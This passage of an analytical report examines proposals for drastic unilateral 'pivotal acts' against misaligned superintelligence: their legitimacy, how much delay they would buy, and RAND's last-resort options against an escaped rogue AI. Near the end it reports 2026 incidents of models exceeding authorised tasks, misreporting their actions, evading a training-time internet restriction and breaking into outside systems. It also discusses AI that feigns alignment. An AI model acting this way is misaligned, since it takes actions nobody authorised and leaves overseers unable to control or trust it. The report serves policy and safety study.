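# Drastic Unilateral Action to Prevent Misaligned Superintelligence: Legitimacy and Feasibility

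## What drastic protective actions are and why they are proposed

Drastic protective actions are exceptional, usually coercive steps that would prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence or stop one that already exists. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks and has goals that conflict with human survival or human control. Proposals range from national bans on some kinds of AI research to sabotage and military force. In the most disputed proposals, one developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), one state or one bloc acts unilaterally, deciding for everyone without the agreement of the people affected.

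Proposals to ban superintelligence define the term differently, which affects what they would forbid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from the American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold. It would cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, even if it surpasses humans at none. Neither definition mentions the system's goals, so both include aligned superintelligence (whose goals fit with what people want) as well as misaligned superintelligence. This may be because capabilities are easier to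 test than goals.

American officials have begun to use the word "superintelligence" even more loosely. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his administration would write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A federal promise to encourage super intelligence may therefore refer to AI in general.

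### The term "pivotal act"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined the best-known term for a drastic protective action, "pivotal act". He uses it to mean a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by ensuring that no one builds a misaligned superintelligence. The term first appeared around 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, but for years few people used it. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* recounts hearing it in discussion only from 2020, and much more often after MIRI released a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. It suggests that most people probably picked the term up from context and never read the definition.

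The definition has also changed. At first, a "pivotal" event was anything that would make a large difference a billion years later, for good or ill, and the examples included an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This confused arguments about how hard a pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the page so that the term covers only beneficial actions, and the destructive events became "existential catastrophes".

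The bar for a pivotal act is very high. Arbital's *Pivotal act* explains it with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but would not count. A cure for cancer would not count either, because the dealing would continue afterwards. The article lists a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies only as a borderline case, which suggests that Yudkowsky meant to include little of ordinary AI policy.

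In Arbital's most detailed example, which involves no attack on anyone, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times human speed. In one calendar year, they would complete 500,000 researcher-years of work. They might still fail to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals compatible with human interests, but they would work much faster than other laboratories and could check their work for as long as they liked. Yudkowsky considers that improvement in the odds enough to make the upload pivotal.

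The same list includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. This item gave the term its reputation. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying every graphics processing unit, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate it. He chose it because it slightly overestimates how powerful an AI would need to be to stop all rival projects, and because it is so plainly unrealistic that he can reassure anyone it outrages. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether a proposed method could make an AI safe if that AI were powerful enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

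Burning the chips once would not be enough, because manufacturers would make more. People who use the term "pivotal act" disagree about whether a mere delay can ever qualify. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to applying the term to anything that holds up advanced AI for a few years or decades. A commenter on the post replies that a delay does qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second project will secure a good outcome provided humanity survives those six years. That seems the better reading, since Arbital's own list allows for temporary prevention. It also means that judging whether an action is pivotal requires knowing what is supposed to happen next.

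### The argument for acting

Without its technical detail, the argument for drastic action has three steps.

1. An AI with greatly superhuman abilities and unaligned goals could cause human extinction.
2. If the first project to reach that level builds a safe system, its success does not by itself stop a later project from building an unsafe one.
3. Therefore someone must stop the later projects.

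Yudkowsky defends the extinction claim mainly by arguing that there would be no second chances. Engineers normally learn from failures, but past some level of AI capability, the first serious failure would kill the people who would have learned from it. The likelihood of such a failure is deeply disputed. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes. Even the low end of Hinton's range is enough to support the argument, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

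A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, challenges the most extreme version of the claim, in which everyone dies at once without warning. An AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too, since people run the power stations and factories that keep its computers working. This is a good objection to the sudden scenario, but it is weaker against extinction in general because an AI could wait until it no longer needed human workers. If it had to wait, people might have time to notice, and the case for taking extreme measures years in advance would be somewhat weaker.

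The risk from later projects depends heavily on how much a safe leader makes them safer. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading project gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, however careful the leader was. If the leader's example and methods cut each project's chance to 2%, the combined chance falls to about 10%.

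Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, thinks building AI carefully can help a lot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy a leader's safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. One critic of the pivotal-act idea, in the discussion already mentioned, expects AI safety to resemble safety at nuclear power stations, which comes mostly from many layers of defence and very little from a single heroic intervention. A defender replied that this is a generalisation about complex systems, and that anyone who relies on it will die if AI happens to be the exception.

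Both sides have a point, but the pessimists are right that one reckless project can keep the total risk high. Suppose four of the five later projects adopt good practices and have a 2% chance of catastrophe each, while the fifth ignores them and has a 50% chance. The total risk is then about 54%, higher than when all five were moderately careless, and nearly all of it comes from the fifth project. Competition for recruits and customers pushes companies towards good practices, but it may have little effect on a secretive state programme.

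Even if all this is true, it shows only that someone must stop the later projects. The first two steps don't show that the first developer should do this, or that force is justified. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch reports that many of his acquaintances hold, sometimes jokingly and sometimes not, that the only or best way to reduce the risk is for one team with a safe AI to forcibly shut down all other projects. He considers the arguments for this flawed. Defenders of this view must also argue that governments will not act in time, that the team could succeed, and that everyone else's reaction would not leave the world in more danger than before. Yudkowsky adds the premise that any action weak enough to be safe would be too weak to work. Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions achieve the same outcome through many acts.

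MIRI's position shows how wide the gap is, because it still holds the first two steps in about their strongest form but now argues for an international prohibition. Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects the third step. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

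### What could be done, and by whom

The possible actions can be roughly ranked by how coercive they are. The least coercive is for a developer to pause its own work. Anthropic, for example, has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the company's commitments "voluntary and unilateral", but they are unilateral only in that Anthropic did not wait for others. They bind nobody else, so they hardly raise the problem of one party deciding for the rest.

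The next kind of action is compulsion by law. Sanders and Casar's proposed bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and would ban superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to twenty years in prison. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. This is large-scale coercion, but it is public and open to challenge in court, and a later Congress could repeal it.

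Covert sabotage means secretly damaging or disabling another party's systems. The victim cannot object beforehand and may not know afterwards whom to blame. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. Open force, the most drastic option, includes seizing or destroying facilities and going to war over them.

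More drastic actions are not always more effective. A law covering every large data centre in the world would achieve more than a raid on one of them. Milder actions can also lead to more drastic ones, since a ban has to deal with those who defy it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, accepts that some governments might press ahead, and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement. Anyone who supports a treaty of that kind has to decide how drastic its enforcement may be.

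Each actor has different options. A developer can pause its own work at once, and with a sufficiently powerful AI it might be able to disable its rivals, but it has no lawful power over them. A state can legislate for companies on its own territory and use export controls, spies and armies against those elsewhere. A coalition of states can reach further, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, describes major governments jointly preventing anyone from building superintelligence. The coalition would act by agreement among its members but unilaterally towards countries that refused to join. It would also take the longest to assemble, and MIRI's team concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

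### Effectiveness, rightness and authority

A pivotal act raises three separate questions: whether it would work, whether it would be right, and whether the actor has the authority to take it. People who argue about pivotal acts often answer one and assume they have answered all three. The third question concerns legitimacy, the rightful authority to impose a decision on others. An actor can lack legitimacy even when its decision is wise and likely to succeed.

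Suppose a developer learns that a foreign rival is weeks away from a dangerous system and secretly disables the rival's computers. Suppose the developer was right about the danger, the sabotage worked, and nobody was hurt. The action would be right, or at least excusable, under many moral theories. But nobody had given the developer the authority to make that decision for its own country or the rival's, and it did not gain that authority by being right about the danger.

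*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States. A ban passed by Parliament would have clear authority over companies in Britain, but it would not directly affect a data centre in Texas, and it could still be a bad law.

The three-step argument is mostly about the stakes. If the estimated chance of extinction rises from 10% to 90%, the moral case for stopping a reckless project becomes much stronger, but stopping it is technically no easier. The developer gains no authority either, unless an emergency can confer authority on whoever is able to act. Some people believe it can, but that claim needs its own defence.

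### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of its history the pivotal act was a topic for internet forums. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office gave these incidents as the reason for his bill. Some developers paused training. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and Casar replied that only a ban would be enough. The midterm elections had made legislation more likely, but a ban would still need Republican votes to survive the veto of a president who has promised to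 encourage superintelligence. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so even if all of them voted for a ban, it would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Sanders intends to bring the bill back in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

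## How much time an action could buy

A drastic action delays AI development only until other people replace what it removed. How long that takes depends on what was removed and how fast the industry was growing beforehand. Most one-off actions would cause a delay of months, or at best a few years.

### What would have to be held back

Training an advanced AI takes specialised chips, factories to make them, good algorithms, and people who know how to use them. Existing trained models also help, because a new project can build on them. If an action removes one of these, the others remain and can be used to replace it.

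Burning all GPUs would leave the few factories that make them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that a single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that in 2026 China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia. This concentration would make chip production easier to monitor under a treaty. But if a factory were destroyed, people would still know how to build another.

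A trained model is a computer file that people can copy, and many developers publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier (the most capable models of the day) by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Destroying every large data centre would therefore leave capable models on ordinary computers around the world. None of these models is a superintelligence, but a restarted project could build on them.

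Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, GPT-4 scores 126. OpenAI released it in March 2023 after training it with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took about a fifth as much computation to train and scores 146. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of at least 1.8 a year, and probably much more, since the newer model is far better. Some of the gain may come from training on the output of larger models, which would be harder to repeat if those models were gone.

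Expertise is the hardest thing to take away. Researchers would still have their knowledge after a raid on a data centre, and a law can only restrict what they do with it. This is why MIRI's proposed international halt would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large-scale training.

### A model of the delay

A small model shows how much it matters whether an action destroys chips or the ability to produce them. The arithmetic was done for this report as an illustration and is not a published forecast.

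Count today's stock of AI chips as 1, and suppose the stock grows by a factor g each year. An action destroys a fraction f of the chips once, and production continues unharmed. After t years the stock is

g^t − f

because the factories keep adding the chips they would have added anyway, and only the destroyed ones are missing.

Recent estimates of g lie between 2.5 and 3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grew by a lower factor of 2.6 over the most recent year, and finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate. An Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers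 found that the computing power of the leading ones also grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. The record for a single data centre has since risen faster.

The table shows what happens when an action destroys 90% of the chips.

| What the action does | Resulting delay | g = 2.5 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 90% of chips, leaves production intact | Time until today's stock returns | 8 months | 7 months |
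| Destroys 90% of chips, leaves production intact | Lateness in reaching ten times today's stock | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Destroys 90% of chips and of production | Time until today's stock returns | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Destroys 90% of chips and of production, while algorithms improve threefold a year | Time until chips and algorithms together match today's | 14 months | 13 months |

The delays in the first two rows are short because most AI chips are new. If the stock triples every year, factories will make twice as many chips in the next twelve months as exist now. Even destroying every chip in the world would set the industry back by only one doubling time, which is about nine months when g is 2.5 and under eight when it is 3. The loss also matters less as the stock grows. When the industry would otherwise have had ten units of chips, it has 9.1, and it makes up the difference in about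 a month.

Damage to production lasts longer because it compounds. If the stock of chips and their production both fall to a tenth of their previous levels and then regrow at the old rate, the stock at every later date is a tenth of what it would have been. It therefore reaches each level late, by the time the industry needs to grow tenfold. Better algorithms shorten this delay. If they triple what each chip can achieve every year while the stock grows 2.5 times, effective computing power grows 7.5 times a year and recovers from a tenfold loss in 14 months. The assumed threefold rate may be too fast for a world short of chips, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

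Some of the model's other assumptions matter little, such as the assumption that chips don't wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also expects retirements to have only a small effect on the total. The assumption that production would regrow at its old rate matters much more. Production might regrow faster if governments spent emergency money on rebuilding, or more slowly if replacement factories took years to produce anything. If all production stopped for two years and then resumed where it left off, the delays in the first two rows would each grow by two years.

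Growth could also slow. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the leading developers can sustain their current growth in computing power without an economic transformation. If g fell to 1.5, restoring today's stock after a 90% loss of chips would take about 19 months, or 5.7 years if production fell too. Drastic action would then gain more time but be less urgent.

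The world's total stock of AI chips is a poor guide to what one determined project could do. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million of them. A 90% loss would have left 1.6 million, nearly as many as OpenAI had. The remaining chips would have been scattered among many owners, but a government that gathered them could have kept a leading project going with little delay. An action against the five developers with the most computing power would probably have missed more than half of the world's running chips.

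### How far behind the followers are

If the leading AI developers halt only their own work, the time gained depends on how far behind the others are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper predicts that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

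Newer measurements fit the six-month figure fairly well. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the gap at about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Britain's AI Security Institute compared cybersecurity skills. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as an American model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer exercises. That makes the gap four to seven months, down from six to ten in the institute's earlier tests. The results differ partly because each organisation used its own tests, and a model can be closer to the frontier in some skills than in others.

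Even if followers are only six months behind, an American pause could delay superintelligence by longer than that. Followers may move quickly because they can copy published methods and know what is possible. Once they caught up, they would have to develop new methods themselves, with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An American pause might therefore hold the frontier still for six months and slow it afterwards, provided that the chips American companies no longer needed did not go abroad. The tests also mostly cover released models, so developers with better private models may have a longer lead than the tests suggest. Six months is probably nearer the low end of the delay an American pause would cause, but it is far short of the decades that Scher and his co-authors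 think the world may need.

### Why a one-off action fades

When Critch criticised the idea of one team shutting down all its rivals, a sceptical reader asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. The reader argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their factories in a more hostile race than before. A defender of the idea replied that melting the GPUs would count as a pivotal act only if something also stopped people from making new ones. The defender suggested AI-driven propaganda, or tiny machines that would keep destroying chips indefinitely, but admitted that neither was very realistic. The sceptic thought people would find ways round the machines, and that a team able to prevent rebuilding would in effect have to become a world government.

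This last claim goes a little too far, because an international inspectorate could prevent rebuilding without governing anything else. But preventing rebuilding would still require someone to have lasting power over what others build, and a single strike does not provide that.

Permanent control over rivals might still leave little time to think. Another argument from the same online debates uses a scenario in which an AI built for a pivotal act shuts down every competing project for good, with the authority of the UN Security Council. It lets a worldwide electorate choose the goals of a far more powerful successor. People must still choose quickly because of "internal time pressure", which comes from something other than competing projects, such as the coalition in charge being about to split. All the proposed goals are good except one, whose flaw nobody has noticed. If the electorate picks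 that one, humanity dies out contentedly over a few dozen generations.

The story doesn't explain the hurry, so it shows only that this could happen. Still, it is a reason not to count all the time gained over rivals as time for careful research. It is also a reason to study, before any drastic action, which goals would be safe, since there may be little chance to do so afterwards.

A lasting delay needs continuing enforcement, which would have to reach further every year. Suppose that training a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips today, and that algorithms improve threefold a year. Five years later, about 400 chips would be enough, and inspectors would be looking for something the size of a small business's server room. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the project would still need about 13,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. Controls on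 chips alone would gradually become less effective. Adding controls on research could keep enforcement manageable for much longer, but would intrude further into what scientists may study and publish.

### What the time would be for

A delay is valuable mainly for what people do during it. Scher and his co-authors want time to solve alignment, which they believe developers are not on track to do before building the first superintelligence. Nobody knows how long solving alignment would take, but a rough calculation shows why the length of the delay matters so much.

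Suppose the work needs between 0 and 30 more years, with every length equally likely, and the world has less than 30 years to finish it. Each extra year then adds a one-in-thirty chance of finishing in time. A six-month pause raises that chance by under 2 percentage points, a 14-month delay by about 4, and an enforced ten-year halt by 33.

Four percentage points is a large gain when the alternative may be human extinction, so a short delay could be worthwhile if achieving it did little harm. But a violent action that caused a 14-month delay would make matters worse if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than those four points, for instance by starting a war or driving AI projects into secrecy. The calculation also depends on safety research continuing at its usual pace. Much of that research consists of experiments on large models, so destroying most of the world's chips would slow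 it too. A voluntary pause on training new models would avoid this problem, because researchers could keep studying existing models.

A short delay may be most useful for arranging a longer one. Six months is very little time to solve alignment, but governments that were already alarmed might use it to agree on inspections and begin counting chips. They would need to have plans ready and trust each other enough to negotiate, and an unannounced attack by one of them would make that trust much harder to establish.

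## What means exist, and whether an AI could be trusted to use them

Governments have few ways to stop an AI that has escaped human control and copied itself around the world, and none of them looks reliable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would fight the escaped one.

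### Last resorts against an escaped AI

Vermeer asked whether the United States should include any of these options in its plans for the worst kind of AI emergency. He assumed that the AI was spreading across the world's computers, or soon would be, that it could keep running without human maintainers, and that officials had already judged it an imminent and catastrophic danger. He considered only options that might work worldwide and that the United States could carry out quickly by itself. This excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it.

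A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the AI's hardware. Vermeer thinks this option would be viable only under four conditions. The pulse would have to damage the right equipment, which nobody can confirm without setting one off, and data centre buildings would partly shield the computers inside. The United States would need enough weapons, possibly hundreds for a worldwide effect. The attack would have to harm the AI more than the people fighting it, who would lose electricity and communications. And other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, although the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

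Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. Even if each had a generous 70% chance and they were independent, all four would hold only 24% of the time. Some failures would be much worse than others. If the pulse missed the AI's hardware, people would lose their power grids without stopping the AI. If another country retaliated, there would be a nuclear war as well as a rogue AI.

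Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread further and for its copies to coordinate. But no one can switch the internet off from a single point, because its traffic can take many routes, and companies and institutions in many countries control those routes. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time. Partial disruption might be feasible for a while, but a capable AI might find ways around it, since some of the systems that keep the internet usable exist mainly for people's convenience and the AI might not need them.

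Shutting down the internet would harm people more certainly than it would harm the AI. Banks, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of power stations and factories all depend on the internet. A shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

Specialised AI would do less damage. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He rates these tools as more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are highly speculative. To beat an adaptable opponent, a hunter/killer AI might need the same independence that made the opponent dangerous, and restrictions that kept it under human control might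 leave it too weak to win. Vermeer suggests that more computing power might make up for these restrictions, since the hunter could have whole data centres at its disposal while the rogue AI would have to scavenge.

He suggests combining the options, with the pulse as the last resort, but doubts that even a combination would be enough. The options could also interfere with each other. Cutting off the internet would isolate the hunter/killer AI as well as its target, and a pulse might destroy the data centres that gave the hunter its advantage.

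Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably fail, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. RAND has also worked on preparation, in the report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) and in a crisis exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

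Vermeer calls his study preliminary, and it deals with an AI that has already spread nearly everywhere. A government that caught a rogue AI while it was still in one or two data centres could cut the power, with far less damage. A dangerous AI therefore becomes harder to stop as it spreads, which gives anyone planning to use force a reason to act early. But they would have weaker evidence at that stage, and the AI may not yet have done anything to show that it is dangerous.

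### Why a weak AI might not be enough

The earliest possible action is to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky thinks this would itself take a very powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop every other project from destroying the world.

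He argues that if people could stop all dangerous projects with the abilities they already have, they would not need to wait for an AI. He thinks they can't, because rival projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them. The AI would therefore have to do something its makers could not work out for themselves. But in his view, an AI able to do that in the real world, against opposition, could also do enormous harm if its goals were wrong.

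Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't avoid the danger by building an AI with only the one useful ability, because abilities generalise, and any method good enough to drive red cars can drive blue cars too. Training the AI until it performed the task reliably would be difficult as well. Training usually relies on a huge number of easily repeated attempts, and nobody would get a thousand tries at burning all the GPUs, because other people would notice. Yudkowsky compares an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as its design keeps it from melting down. Something that is safe without such a design, such as a sponge, couldn't stop a rival from building a superintelligence.

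This argument works well against the proposals Yudkowsky has in mind, such as improving public debate with a scientifically literate chatbot, because they would not stop a determined rival. It is less convincing as proof that no safe option exists. Part of his evidence is that people in his community have looked for a pivotal weak act and not found one, but a small community's search cannot settle what every possible AI could do.

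The dilemma also treats a lack of agreement as a lack of ability. Governments could together close the world's largest AI data centres with court orders and police officers if they agreed to do so. An AI that helped them agree, for example by designing inspections that rivals could trust, would not need power over anybody. Yudkowsky could answer that such help would come too late, since a treaty takes years and he expects followers to catch up within months. That is a serious worry, but it is about politics and has little to do with the AI's weakness.

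### Whether the plan is circular

The case for a pivotal act rests on the fact that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Yet the AI that carried out the act would have to be aligned well enough to do it without killing everyone. A developer with such an AI would already have solved much of the problem that the act was supposed to give the world time to solve.

The plan is not completely circular, because Yudkowsky asks for very little alignment. He says he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Such an AI would not need ideal values, nor would it need to be safe to leave in charge of the future. A developer could in principle meet this low standard first, then use the time gained to work on fuller alignment. Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he believes present methods will not meet even the low standard.

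Using an imperfect AI to stop other projects could reduce the total risk, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose again that five later projects each carry an independent 10% risk, for a combined risk of about 41%. If a developer could stop all five by using an AI that also carries a 10% risk, the total risk would fall to 10%, because the world would be taking one gamble instead of five. If the act had only a 50% chance of working, the total would be about 28%, which is still an improvement.

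But this result depends on the projects failing independently. If every developer uses similar methods, the same hidden flaw could affect all their systems. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all six AIs are dangerous and a 90% chance that none of them is. The risk is then 10% whether or not the developer acts.

The task could also make the AI more dangerous. Overpowering unwilling rivals requires more freedom and ability than most work developers give an AI. If this raised the risk from 10% to more than 41%, acting would be worse than waiting, even if the later projects failed independently.

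A pivotal act therefore makes most sense for a developer that has good reason to think its AI is much safer than its rivals' systems will be. It could also publish its safety methods, which would harm nobody. The argument for force would then depend on rivals ignoring those methods.

### Whether a narrow task would need less alignment

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that an AI may need much less alignment to do one job than to run the world. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had struggled to do for decades. Nobody has to worry about its values, because it does nothing else. An AI can be very good in one field without being able to do everything, so Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars has limits.

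This reply works best for problems of design. An AI could help invent a tamper-proof device for counting chips, which human engineers could test before anyone installed it. It could also find weaknesses in important software for people to repair. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would protect people whether it was misaligned or obeying a criminal or a rogue state. If such defences were possible, nobody would need to stop every rival project. But engineers would have to build them before ever facing a superintelligence, and could not be sure that they would work.

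The reply is much weaker for a forcible act. To disable projects whose owners resisted, an AI would have to anticipate how people would react, find what they had hidden, and change its plans when something went wrong. These are general abilities, and human supervisors might not have time to check each step.

The number of decisions matters as well. Suppose an AI stays within its instructions in 99.9% of important decisions. It then has a 99% chance of never overstepping them over ten decisions, but only a 37% chance over 1,000. To have a 99% chance over 1,000 decisions, it could overstep in only about one decision in 100,000. Many oversteps would be harmless and supervisors would catch others, but a long operation against opponents would still require a far more reliable AI than a short task would.

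This calculation assumes that oversteps are accidental. Yudkowsky also worries about an AI that deliberately appears more aligned than it is. Such an AI might behave perfectly in every small decision and fail in the one that mattered, so shortening the task would not help much.

Tasks narrow enough for people to check mostly produce designs and tools. Someone would still have to persuade or compel other countries to use them, so a narrow AI could make an agreement easier to reach or enforce but could hardly replace one.

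### Whether current models stay within their authority

The most advanced models do not reliably stay within the authority people give them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what it found in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation.

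The same model had become better at completing difficult tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the work is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it remains difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. This resembles the problem Vermeer foresaw with hunter/killer AI. It would be especially serious in a pivotal act, where the AI would constantly meet obstacles, many of them people with every right to stand in its way.

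In a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model, working as an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself), got round a restriction meant to keep it off the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The delay seems to have done little harm, but two and a half hours might be too long to prevent damage in a fast attack on rivals' computers.

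Britain's AI Security Institute has tested how models behave when they have a chance to attack computer systems without permission. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations, the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. The institute stressed that the tests did not attack any real systems.

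Agents have also broken into real systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents reached systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, Australia's public health insurance scheme and a German coding forum. Digital Trends reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case had escaped from a cybersecurity test and were trying to complete their assignment.

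These cases don't show how often models overstep their authority in ordinary use, because the news rarely covers uneventful runs. They also aren't good evidence that any of the models was trying to take power. At least in the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have pursued an assigned task too hard. That is a milder failure than the one Yudkowsky fears, but it could still ruin a pivotal act. An AI ordered to disable one dangerous project might also disable a hospital that shared the project's data centre, or treat officials who tried to call it off as obstacles.

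OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, which is encouraging. The company plans to investigate their cause, keep the same base model and train later versions to behave correctly. Developers can repeat this cycle many times with a commercial product. They could rehearse parts of a pivotal act in simulation, but they could not attempt a real one, correct the AI's mistakes and start again. OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If that is true of ordinary development, no developer is close to having an AI it could trust with a forcible act against the rest of the industry.

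### Whether a model would refuse its own developer

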